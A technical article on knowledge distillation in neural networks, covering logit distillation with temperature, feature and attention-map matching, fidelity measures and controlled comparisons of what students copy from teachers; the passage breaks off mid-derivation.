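# Feature matching and attention transfer in knowledge distillation: when a student network learns how its teacher generalises

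## Teachers, students and the signals a student can copy

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and has already been trained, and its weights stay fixed while the student learns. The student is usually smaller and learns from the teacher's responses to a set of inputs, with or without the correct answers. The usual reason for distillation is that a large network may be accurate but too slow, or need too much memory, to run on a phone. Pruning addresses the same problem by removing parameters from the large network. Distillation leaves that network unchanged and trains a new one, as Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*.

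A student can train on the intermediate results computed by each of the teacher's layers, as well as on the teacher's final output. Much of the research on copying intermediate results concerns image classification, where a network assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

### Training, accuracy and generalisation

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, often many millions of them. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The training program takes an example (or a small batch), computes the loss, and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with other examples many thousands of times. Adding a second term to the loss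 makes the program adjust the weights to reduce that term too. The distillation methods that follow are mostly choices of which extra term to add.

A network generalises to the extent that it does well on inputs that were absent from its training. This is the goal, rather than a low loss on the training examples. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, points out that a network could memorise its training data and answer perfectly on all of it, with no guarantee that it works on anything new. Researchers therefore hold back a test set. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network's top-scoring class is correct, and test error is the remaining share. Hanada also warns against the common mistake of choosing between designs by their test scores, because this fits the choice to the test set. Researchers use a third set of data, the validation set, to make such choices.

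This literature often uses two families of datasets, CIFAR and ImageNet. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format and split but 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images for each. ImageNet in its standard form has 1,000 classes, over a million training photographs and 50,000 validation images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the annual recognition contest based on it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that papers usually report accuracy on the validation images because the test labels are not public. Researchers can also tune against those validation images,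 which is the situation Hanada warns about.

### Convolutional layers and feature maps

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across it. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. *Lecture 7* of an MIT machine learning course (Shen, 2026) begins with a one-dimensional example, in which the filter (−1, 1) slides along the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and gives 1, −1, 1, 0. The output is positive where the values rise, negative where they fall and zero where they are flat. A two-dimensional filter can detect an edge or a patch of texture in the same way. Training adjusts the filters' weights, so nobody has to design them.

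Each filter in a layer produces one grid of responses, called a channel. A layer with C filters produces C channels, which stack into a tensor (a block of numbers) of C channels by H by W positions, called the layer's feature map. Some teaching material, including Shen's lecture, calls each single channel a feature map, while distillation papers usually mean the whole block. The C numbers at any one position together describe what the layer has detected there. The next layer applies its filters across all C channels, so later layers can respond to combinations, such as edges that form a wheel, or wheels and windows that form a car. The grid commonly shrinks in later layers. Near the end of a standard ImageNet network it may be only 7 × 7, but with 512 channels the feature map still holds 25,088 numbers for one picture.

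### Patches, tokens and self-attention

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of H × W pixels with patches of P × P pixels has N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 picture with 16 × 16 patches has 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed length, called a token, and the network adds to it a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also uses an extra token, the class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state feeds the classifier.

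The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with a self-attention block and a small feed-forward network. In self-attention, every token yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The block compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The token then receives the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and leaving out a customary scaling factor, the operation is

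$$\text{softmax}(QK^\top)\,V$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The matrix softmax(QKᵀ) is the self-attention map. Its entry in row i and column j gives how much token i draws on token j. A layer normally runs several such operations in parallel, called heads, each with a map of its own.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) stresses that information passes between a transformer's tokens only through the self-attention map, while everything else in the layer works on each token separately. A student can therefore copy how the teacher routes information between tokens without also copying its features. This is hard in a convolutional network, because a convolution gathers information from neighbouring positions and computes new features in the same step.

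### Logits, softmax and temperature

Both kinds of network end in the same way. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a version with an adjustable temperature T. If the teacher's logits are $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, its probability for class i is

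$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

Ordinary softmax has T = 1. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the logits before the exponential magnifies them, so the probabilities come out more even. Suppose a teacher sees a photograph of a BMW and has only three classes to choose from, with logits of 10, 5 and 0:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
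| car | 10 | 0.9933 | 0.665 |
| garbage truck | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.245 |
| carrot | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.090 |

The classes are in the same order in both columns. At T = 1, though, the two wrong classes have probabilities so close to zero that a student could ignore them with hardly any increase in its loss.

Logit distillation trains the student on the softened column. Write $q_i(T)$ for the student's probabilities at the same temperature, y for the correct label (probability 1 on the right class, 0 elsewhere), and $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ for the cross-entropy, a standard loss for comparing two sets of probabilities. The student then minimises

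$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p(T),\,q(T)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q(1)\big)$$

The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, the second pulls it towards the label, and α sets the balance between them. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the label term. After training, the student runs at T = 1 like any other network.

The factor T² looks odd, but it has a simple origin. The gradient of $H(p(T), q(T))$ with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. When T is large compared with the logits, $\exp(z_i/T)$ is close to $1 + z_i/T$. If the logits of each network also average zero over the N classes, the gradient becomes approximately

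$$\frac{z_i - v_i}{N\,T^2}$$

Without the correction, raising the temperature far enough would leave the teacher with almost no influence on the student's training. The same expression shows that at high temperature the student is in effect minimising the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's. Rich Caruana and collaborators had used this method earlier to compress an ensemble (a group of networks with averaged predictions) into a single model. At lower temperatures, very negative logits have less influence on the student. That can help, because the teacher's own training hardly constrains them and they may be mostly noise. In tests on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that any temperature above 8 worked about equally well for a student with 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers, while a student with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures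 between 2.5 and 4.

This formulation is more than a decade old and still serves as a baseline. *Integrating Knowledge Distillation Methods* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted way of distilling outputs. Current papers tend to write the first term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that does not depend on the student. Mansourian and colleagues list later variants, including ones that standardise the logits first, set a separate temperature for each image, or split the loss into one part for the correct class and another for the other classes.

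### Why soft outputs carry more than a label

A label names one class and marks all the others as equally wrong. Hinton and colleagues observed that a good network shown an image of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and still rate it many times likelier than "carrot". They argued that these ratios reveal a lot about how the teacher tends to generalise.

A second student might have logits of 10 for car, 0 for garbage truck and 5 for carrot. It is exactly as confident of the right answer as the teacher, so the label term of the loss is the same for both networks. The soft term distinguishes them, since the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student is 0.033 at T = 1 and 0.155 at T = 5, or about 3.9 after multiplying by T².

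Labels also fall short because many photographs show several things. Kisel and colleagues estimate that between 15% and 21% of ImageNet's validation images contain objects from more than one of its classes. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least eleven other classes, including a keyboard and a printer. A teacher's probabilities, spread over several classes, can describe such a picture better than the single label does, provided they are accurate.

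Early evidence that this extra information reaches the student came from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on all 60,000 training images, with random shifts of up to two pixels and strong regularisation (measures that discourage memorising). It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained without regularisation made 146 errors, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20, even though its own training images were not shifted. The difference between 146 and 74 overstates the teacher's specific contribution, because the smaller network had no regularisation when trained alone, and another form of regularisation might also have reduced its errors.

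In their next experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still correctly classified 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test set, and the 133 it missed made up nearly two thirds of its 206 errors. It missed most of these because its bias for the class 3 was much too low. When the researchers raised that bias, the student missed only 14 of the 3s. They chose the new value by looking at test performance, so this result somewhat overstates the student's accuracy, but adjusting one bias cannot teach a network the shape of a digit. The student must have learned that from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

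### Three signals to copy

Outputs have limits as a training signal. Mansourian and colleagues note that they give no insight into the teacher's intermediate layers, and that a student may struggle to learn from them alone, especially if its architecture differs from the teacher's. The obvious remedy is to copy something from inside. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, did so with a teacher's full feature map, which they called a hint. Attention maps are a narrower choice. Surveys such as *Quantum Knowledge Distillation* (2026) file feature maps and attention maps together under "feature-based" distillation, but the two ask very different things of a student:

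| Signal | What the student has to match | Numbers per picture (typical ImageNet case) | What the signal omits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | softened class probabilities | 1,000 | everything before the last layer |
| Full feature map | every channel at every position of one layer | 25,088 (512 × 7 × 7) | nothing in that layer |
| Attention map, convolutional network | strength of response at each position | 49 (7 × 7) | which channels responded |
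| Attention map, transformer | how much each token draws on each other token | 38,809 per head (197 × 197) | what the tokens contain |

A student can also copy several signals at once. *Vision Transformers on the Edge* (2025) describes MiniViT, a compression method for vision transformers that sums separate losses on the logits, self-attention and hidden states. Having more to match does not necessarily make a better student, and a close match on any of these signals differs from fidelity, the agreement between the two networks' predictions on new inputs.

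### Two methods called attention transfer

"Attention transfer" refers to two largely unrelated methods. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) mainly uses convolutional networks that have no attention mechanism. Its main method computes an activation attention map by summing the magnitudes in a layer's feature map over the channels, which gives one number per position. The student learns to produce a map similar to the teacher's while also learning the labels. The map is a summary of the layer's responses, and the network doesn't use it in its own computation.

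Li and colleagues transfer self-attention maps between vision transformers. The network uses these maps in its computation, so replacing one changes what every later layer receives. The student either uses the teacher's maps directly or computes its own and trains to match the teacher's. In their main experiment, the student is as large as the teacher, and the teacher learned to reconstruct images with missing patches, so the student had no class probabilities to copy. Li and colleagues wanted to find out what the teacher's earlier training had contributed, whereas Zagoruyko and Komodakis wanted a better small network.

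Descriptions in the literature can add to the confusion. Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared their 2016 method with full-feature matching, but Mansourian and colleagues summarise that method as minimising the difference between the feature maps of teacher and student, which would make it full-feature matching itself.

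## What it means to learn a teacher's generalisation, and how to test for it

A very low distillation loss does not show that a student has learned how its teacher generalises, and neither does higher test accuracy than an identical network trained on labels alone. The loss covers only inputs that the student trained on, and the extra accuracy may come from the teacher or from anything else in the training procedure that discourages memorisation.

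A student can resemble its teacher by matching its outputs or features on the training inputs, or by reaching a similar accuracy on new inputs. It can also have fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the teacher on new inputs, including the wrong ones. It can share more specific properties too, such as insensitivity to the same changes in a picture, susceptibility to the same misleading images, or the same loss of accuracy under distribution shift, when test images differ in style or source from the training images. A student may well resemble its teacher in one of these ways but not another, so each needs its own test.

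### Accuracy and agreement

Suppose a teacher and two students each classify 80 of the same 100 test images correctly. Student A misclassifies the same 20 images as the teacher, while student B misclassifies 20 different ones.

| | Agrees on the 80 images the teacher gets right | Agrees on the 20 images the teacher gets wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student A | 80 | 0 to 20 | 80% | 80–100% |
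| Student B | 60 | 0 | 80% | 60% |

Student B is right on the 20 images the teacher gets wrong and wrong on 20 that the teacher gets right, so the two disagree on 40 images. Student A errs on the same images as the teacher, so its agreement score depends on whether it also gives the same wrong answers. Accuracy is identical in all these cases.

High agreement can also arise without copying. If two networks are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on about 64% of images and both are wrong on about 4%. They therefore agree on about 64% to 68% of images, depending on how often they give the same wrong answer. Real networks agree more often than that because some images are easy for all of them and others are hard for all of them. If two networks have accuracies a and b, with a + b at least 1, they must agree on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the inputs and can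 agree on at most 1 − |a − b|, however their errors overlap.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, show that agreement can mislead because it depends partly on accuracy. If three unrelated models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model is not a better distillation of the strongest, since neither learned from the other. They therefore train a second student as a control, using the same procedure but an independent teacher, and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. Only the agreement that the original teacher's own student shows beyond this control is evidence of copying.

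They use two measures of fidelity. With p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's and n test inputs, top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both networks have the same highest-scoring class:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k p_k(x_i) = \arg\max_k q_k(x_i)\big]$$

The average Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole set of probabilities:

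$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p_k(x_i)\,\log\frac{p_k(x_i)}{q_k(x_i)}$$

Only the divergence detects differences in how the two networks rank the wrong classes, as in the BMW example. For networks that write text, even comparing the full probabilities for the next word may be too narrow, and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) evaluates fidelity on complete responses instead.

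### When higher fidelity helps accuracy

Stanton and colleagues left the true labels out of the student's loss in their main experiments, so a conflict with the labels could not explain any failure to match the teacher. In their first, easy case, the teacher was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on only 200 MNIST digits, with about 85% test accuracy. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's outputs for up to 700,000 further character images, agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set and, as expected, was no more accurate.

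The result was different with a ResNet-56, a much deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher (this is self-distillation), so it could in principle have copied the teacher exactly. Stanton and colleagues enlarged the training set in steps with up to 50,000 synthetic images from a generative network. Test agreement rose with each addition but stayed below 80%, while the student's test accuracy fell. The student was more accurate than its teacher when the set was small, and lost that lead as its predictions moved closer to the teacher's.

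A perfect copy has exactly the teacher's accuracy, so a student can outperform its teacher only by differing from it. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives a related trade-off for the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on new inputs and on its training inputs. If the student's training process stays close to the teacher's, its expected gap must also stay close to the teacher's, so a student can get a much smaller gap only by moving away from the teacher. These bounds measure closeness as a divergence between two random training processes, not as agreement on a test set.

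When Stanton and colleagues used an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, the synthetic images again raised the student's agreement with it, and this time the student's accuracy rose slightly as well. An ensemble is clearly more accurate than a single network, so a student can gain accuracy by copying it more closely. Among students of ensembles, the one with the highest fidelity to the teacher was always the best calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities best matched how often it was right, even when it was not the most accurate.

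*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds a strong positive correlation, even in self-distillation, between the gain from distillation and the rise in test agreement with the teacher, compared with a student trained on the same amount of labelled data. This held across several datasets and dataset sizes, although agreement never reached 100%. The authors take it as a sign that alignment with the teacher may drive the gain on small datasets. The correlation is suggestive but cannot show which causes the other, because a student that becomes more accurate for any reason will also tend to agree more with a reasonably accurate teacher.

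### Why the students did not match

Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause of the low agreement. They ruled out lack of capacity, because agreement was low even when student and teacher had the same architecture, and making the student larger hardly helped when the teacher was an ensemble. Agreement was also low with VGG networks (another convolutional family), on ImageNet and in the classification of film reviews. The remaining possible explanations were that the student has too little data to determine what the teacher does on other inputs, or that the training algorithm fails to find a matching student even on the data it has.

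To test the first explanation, they trained ResNet-56 students from a five-network ensemble with various kinds of data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Blending pairs of images at a temperature of 4 gave the highest agreement between student and ensemble, 86%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. The kinds of augmentation that produced the most accurate students did not produce the most faithful ones. Students of an independent teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much as its own student did, which suggests that much of the 86% reflects general competence at the task.

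Another possibility was that the student was learning from the wrong images, since it reused the teacher's training data. Stanton and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two halves and trained the teacher on one. The student was more accurate when it used the teacher's half, but agreed with the teacher more often when it used the fresh half. Using both halves combined these advantages, but the best agreement was still only about 85%.

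To assess the second explanation, we have to look at the training inputs. With ordinary crops and flips, the ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on them, but a large gap remained on the test set. This is the clearest demonstration that matching the teacher on training inputs does not imply fidelity. With heavier augmentation, the student did not match the teacher closely even on the training set: agreement was between 80% and 90% for rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, and about 60% in self-distillation when all of these were combined. Yet the combined augmentation gave better test agreement than other kinds with a closer training match. More varied inputs specify the teacher's behaviour more fully, but they also make it harder for the student to reproduce that behaviour in training.

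A smaller experiment shows how stubborn the training problem is. It used ResNet-20 networks with layer normalisation, since networks with the more common batch normalisation can give different predictions even when all their weights are the same. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training inputs, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. The teacher's own weights would give a perfect match, so a solution certainly exists. The researchers therefore started students part of the way towards it, at

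$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled in a different region of weight space from the teacher's, and the student still disagreed with the teacher on many inputs. At 0.375, training settled in the teacher's region, and agreement jumped to nearly 100%.

Nobody needs to distil a teacher whose trained weights could be copied straight into the student. A more realistic head start is to give the student the teacher's initial weights. This made the two networks' internal activations slightly more similar. Their average score on centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure from 0 to 1, rose from 0.939 to 0.951 in the first stage of the network. That gain is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence about features in general. The shared start did not improve fidelity, as test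 agreement was 77.1% with it and 77.2% without it.

Both explanations are therefore partly right. Stanton and colleagues attribute the disagreement between student and teacher mainly to optimisation, and their weight-mixing experiment supports that for the ResNet-20. For the ResNet-56 with ordinary augmentation, optimisation succeeded on the training inputs, so the remaining disagreement must arise because those inputs don't fully determine how the student behaves on other inputs.

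### Properties that pass to the student

A single agreement score can miss much of what a student copies from its teacher. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the teacher a distinctive property, trained the student without direct exposure to it, and checked whether the student acquired it anyway. They compared three methods, each combined with ordinary training on labels. The output method was logit distillation. The hint method followed FitNets, training a chosen student layer, with a projector, to predict a teacher feature map under a squared-error loss. The contrastive method took the features just before the classifier in both networks and pulled them together for the same image and pushed them apart for different images.

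The colour experiment shows the design well. The teacher was a ResNet-50 that had trained on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and it gave the same answer before and after such a change on 92.5% of test images. The students were smaller ResNet-18 networks that trained on ordinary colours. An increase in their colour invariance might still come from distillation in general, so Ojha and colleagues repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50 that had no colour training. These are the main results, in per cent:

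| Test | Labels only | Output | Hint | Contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy, with a standard ResNet-50 teacher | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| Same answer after a colour change, colour-trained teacher | 71.3 | 82.1 | 72.2 | 79.4 |
| Same answer after a colour change, ordinary teacher | 71.3 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 71.3 |
| Same answer for two random crops, each 30% of the image | 50.3 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
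| Fooled by images designed to fool the teacher | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| Agreement with a VGG-19 teacher on ImageNet photographs | 75.6 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 78.4 |
| Agreement with a VGG-19 teacher on sketches | 33.6 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 40.5 |

The student that copied the colour-trained teacher's outputs gained much of its colour invariance, and most of that gain disappeared when an ordinary teacher was used instead. The hint student gained about one point from the colour-trained teacher and slightly more from the ordinary one, so the hint had transferred nothing about colour. It did no better with crops. Its ImageNet accuracy was still half a point higher than that of the student trained only on labels, so feature matching would have looked like a small success if judged by accuracy alone.

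The hint method did pass on other properties, including the teacher's vulnerability to particular adversarial images. Ojha and colleagues used the teacher's gradients to make changes to images that were too small for a person to notice but were designed to make the teacher err. When a VGG-19 taught a VGG-11, these images fooled the label-only student 62.3% of the time and the hint student 79.8% of the time, the largest rise of the three methods. Adversarial images aimed at an unrelated ResNet-18 fooled the same two students 69.0% and 70.7% of the time, so the hint student had acquired the teacher's particular weaknesses rather than becoming fragile in general. Vulnerability also increased in distilled students that were no more accurate than the label-only student, which shows that a student can copy something from its teacher without becoming more accurate.

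The effect of a hint depends heavily on which layer supplies it. For ResNets, Ojha and colleagues matched a layer near the middle, as is customary, which leaves the later half of the student free to use the features differently from the teacher. When they moved the hint from an early layer towards the output, the student's colour invariance rose steadily. Copying the teacher's outputs even made the student's internal features more like the teacher's than copying a middle layer did.

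The hint method did best in a test with handwritten digits. The teacher trained on grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto patches of photographs, while the students trained only on the grey ones. On coloured digits, accuracy was 72.9% for the label-only student, 91.8% for the output student and 97.1% for the hint student. All were about 99% accurate on grey digits, so an ordinary test set would have shown no difference. Teacher and student had the same small architecture, and the hint came from the teacher's last convolutional layer, which probably left the hint student little freedom to diverge from the teacher.

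A student can learn about colour from its teacher without seeing any. Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, which can be worked through in one dimension. Let the teacher's score be 2x − 1, with a positive score meaning class "+". The student has two training points, x = 0 and x = 2. The labels give only their classes, "−" and "+", so a student trained on labels may place the boundary anywhere between 0 and 2. The teacher's scores at these points are −1 and 3, and the only line through both is 2x − 1, with its boundary at 0.5. A student that matches the scores therefore gives the teacher's answer everywhere, including at points it never saw. With m input dimensions, m + 1 points in general position are enough.

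A deep network has far too many parameters for its training data to determine in this way, but a weaker form of the effect seems to remain. To measure it, Ojha and colleagues took random triplets of digit images, computed the teacher's and student's predictions across the plane through each triplet, and scored their overlap from 0 to 1. For coloured digits, the overlap was 0.42 for the label-only student, 0.67 for the output student and 0.80 for the hint student.

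A student that learns much of its teacher's generalisation can also inherit unwelcome properties. In one experiment, the teacher learned to recognise images by shape from pictures repainted in the styles of various artworks. Putting a heavy weight on copying the teacher's outputs raised the student's preference for shape over texture from 0.21 to 0.50, where 1 means reliance on shape alone. It also lowered the student's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%.

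These experiments cover many combinations of networks but include only two runs per setting, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence. Most of the teachers and students were convolutional, and properties transferred poorly from transformer teachers to convolutional students. Li and colleagues later ran distribution-shift tests on transformer students that had copied self-attention maps.

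### Control models

The ordinary and colour-trained teachers make a good control for one property. For overall fidelity, the most extensive controlled comparison is *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), whose 2026 revision covers 4,189 models trained on images, audio and text. In most of the experiments, the student has the teacher's architecture and starting weights, so it could in principle become an exact copy. Each condition has ten students per teacher, usually with three teachers, and the weight α on the teacher's term of the loss is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

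They compare the distilled students with two kinds of control model. One has the same starting weights as the teacher and learns from labels alone, with the training examples in a different order. It shows how alike two networks become merely because they learn the same task from the same start. The other control keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, 1/K for each of K classes. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms of the loss then merge into one:

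$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y,q) + \alpha\,H(u,q) = H\big((1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,u,\; q\big)$$

where u is the uniform distribution. This is label smoothing, an established way of discouraging overconfidence. With 200 classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.9005 for the correct class and 0.0005 for every other. The student gets softened targets without any information from a teacher.

The table gives accuracy, then top-1 agreement with the teacher, both in per cent, for one teacher per setting. VGGish is a convolutional network for sound, and Nano-GPT is a small transformer that predicts the next character in a text by Shakespeare.

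| Setting | Labels only | Uniform target (α = 0.1) | Distilled (α = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet-18 | 95.2 / 95.5 | 95.7 / 95.8 | 95.4 / 95.8 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.5 / 84.7 | 60.7 / 81.0 | 60.5 / 84.9 |
| TinyImageNet with heavy augmentation, ResNet-50 | 64.0 / 80.4 | 64.6 / 80.5 | 64.2 / 86.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 68.0 / 73.6 | 68.4 / 74.1 | 70.3 / 76.5 |
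| Spoken commands, VGGish | 87.0 / 85.6 | 89.2 / 87.5 | 88.4 / 88.6 |
| Shakespeare, Nano-GPT | 57.4 / 75.4 | 57.6 / 75.8 | 58.1 / 81.8 |

On house numbers, the uniform-target students agreed with the teacher as often as the distilled students did, although they were trained without it. On spoken commands, uniform targets produced almost two thirds of distillation's gain in agreement over the label-only control. A better classifier agrees more often with a good teacher, whatever made it better. Comparing full probabilities distinguishes the two groups of students more clearly, because uniform targets make a network much less confident than the teacher.

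The uniform target also often matched or beat the teacher on accuracy. With heavy augmentation on TinyImageNet, it reached 65.7% at α = 0.5, better than any distilled student in that setting. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation works mainly as data-dependent regularisation, but in their ImageNet and Shakespeare experiments the distilled students were more accurate than both controls. The ImageNet experiment is also the closest to how distillation is normally used, with a large, well-trained teacher and a smaller student, although it involved only one teacher.

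The two TinyImageNet rows suggest why the results vary so much. Without augmentation, the teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with great confidence. Its probabilities on those images were almost the same as the labels, so a student that copied them learned almost nothing new. With augmentation, the teacher's training accuracy fell to 84%, its probabilities contained more information, and agreement was six points higher than in the label-only control. These experiments used a temperature of 1, at which a confident teacher's probabilities reveal little about the wrong classes. The researchers tried higher temperatures on ImageNet and Shakespeare and found lower accuracy. They did not report a similar test for the overconfident TinyImageNet teacher, where a higher temperature would reveal the most.

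### Feature matching under the same controls

Mason-Williams and colleagues applied the same tests to full-feature matching in Nano-GPT. The student learned to reproduce the output of either transformer block 4 or block 5 of the teacher, using a mean squared error loss. In the random control, the student had no genuine teacher features to match.

| Nano-GPT student | Agreement with teacher | Accuracy |
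| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| Block 4 features, α = 0.5 | 75.4% | 57.3% |
| Block 4 features, α = 0.9 | 75.9% | 57.0% |
| Random control for block 4, α = 0.5 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Block 5 features, α = 0.5 | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| Block 5 features, α = 0.9 | 79.6% | 57.6% |
| Outputs, α = 0.5 | 80.0% | 58.3% |
| Outputs, α = 0.9 | 81.8% | 58.1% |

The first row comes from the output-distillation experiment on the same network. In the published comparison for feature matching, the label-only control has an agreement of 74.8%, an accuracy of 57.1% and a loss of 1.473. These figures are identical to those for Pico-GPT, a network of half the width from another experiment, so they probably belong to the wrong model. Using the Pico-GPT control makes feature matching look better on accuracy, since the best block 5 student is 0.6 points ahead of that control but only 0.3 points ahead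 of the Nano-GPT one. It also makes feature matching look worse on test loss. Every feature-matching student has a higher loss than the Pico-GPT control, but the block 5 student at α = 0.9 has a loss of 1.493, which is lower than the Nano-GPT control's 1.559. The reported significance tests may contain the same error.

Compared with the right control, matching block 4 raised agreement by only half a point at most and slightly lowered accuracy at the higher weights. Matching block 5 raised fidelity by about four points at α = 0.9, but accuracy hardly changed. This fits what Ojha and colleagues found when they moved the hint in an image network closer to the output. Copying the outputs directly was better on both measures. The experiment used only one small network and one small text, and the student was the same size as the teacher, so it provides little evidence of how the methods compare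 when the student is narrower.

### Do errors transfer more than correct answers?

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how often the student agrees with its teacher, separating test inputs the teacher gets right from those it gets wrong. In Nano-GPT, output distillation raised agreement over the best control by just over 2 points where the teacher was right and by as much as 10 points where it was wrong. They found the same pattern in audio, in images and in feature matching wherever the student had become clearly more like the teacher. They call this negative asymmetric transfer and regard it as a safety concern, since a student may take on its teacher's faults more readily than its strengths.

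One weakness of the comparison is that agreement has less room to rise on inputs the teacher gets right than on inputs it gets wrong. Where the teacher is right, agreeing with it means being right, and a control that has learned the same task is already right on most of those inputs. Ojha and colleagues had raised the same point about their own results, in which distillation increased agreement more on sketches than on ordinary photographs. The label-only student already agreed with the teacher on three quarters of the photographs, but on only a third of the sketches.

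The published totals for Nano-GPT allow a rough check. The teacher predicts 57.3% of test characters correctly and the label-only control 57.4%, and the two agree on 75.4% of all characters. If c is the control's agreement with the teacher where the teacher is right, and w its agreement where the teacher is wrong, then

$$0.573\,c + 0.427\,w = 0.754$$

The control's remaining correct answers, 0.574 − 0.573c of all characters, fall where the teacher is wrong, so they are all disagreements and cannot exceed 0.427(1 − w). Combining the two conditions gives c ≥ 0.79 and w ≤ 0.71. Agreement therefore had room to rise by at most 21 points where the teacher was right and by at least 29 points where it was wrong.

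The gap may be much wider than that. Suppose the control agrees with the teacher on 91% of the characters the teacher gets right and 55% of those it gets wrong, which fits the totals. That leaves disagreement on 9% and 45%, so gains of 2 and 10 points would each remove about 22% of the disagreement, and proportionally there would be no asymmetry. In their main text, Mason-Williams and colleagues report only the gains over the controls, not the controls' own rates in the two groups, which leaves the objection unanswered.

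Some of their other results suggest that limited room is not the whole explanation. With a Nano-GPT teacher and a Pico-GPT student, they varied the temperature:

| Temperature | Largest gain where the teacher is right | Largest gain where the teacher is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.85 points | 6.32 points |
| 2 | 0.85 points | 3.80 points |
| 4 | 0.11 points | 2.20 points |

The label-only control and the room for improvement were practically the same throughout, but the ratio between the gains rose from about 3 to 1 to 20 to 1. It should have stayed roughly constant if the gains depended only on the room for improvement. The last ratio is imprecise because 0.11 is so small, and the students' accuracy also fell slightly at higher temperatures. Still, the balance between copied errors and copied correct answers evidently depends on how the student trains as well as on where the control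 started.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also offer a mechanism. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logit for a wrong class k is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \alpha\,p_k$$

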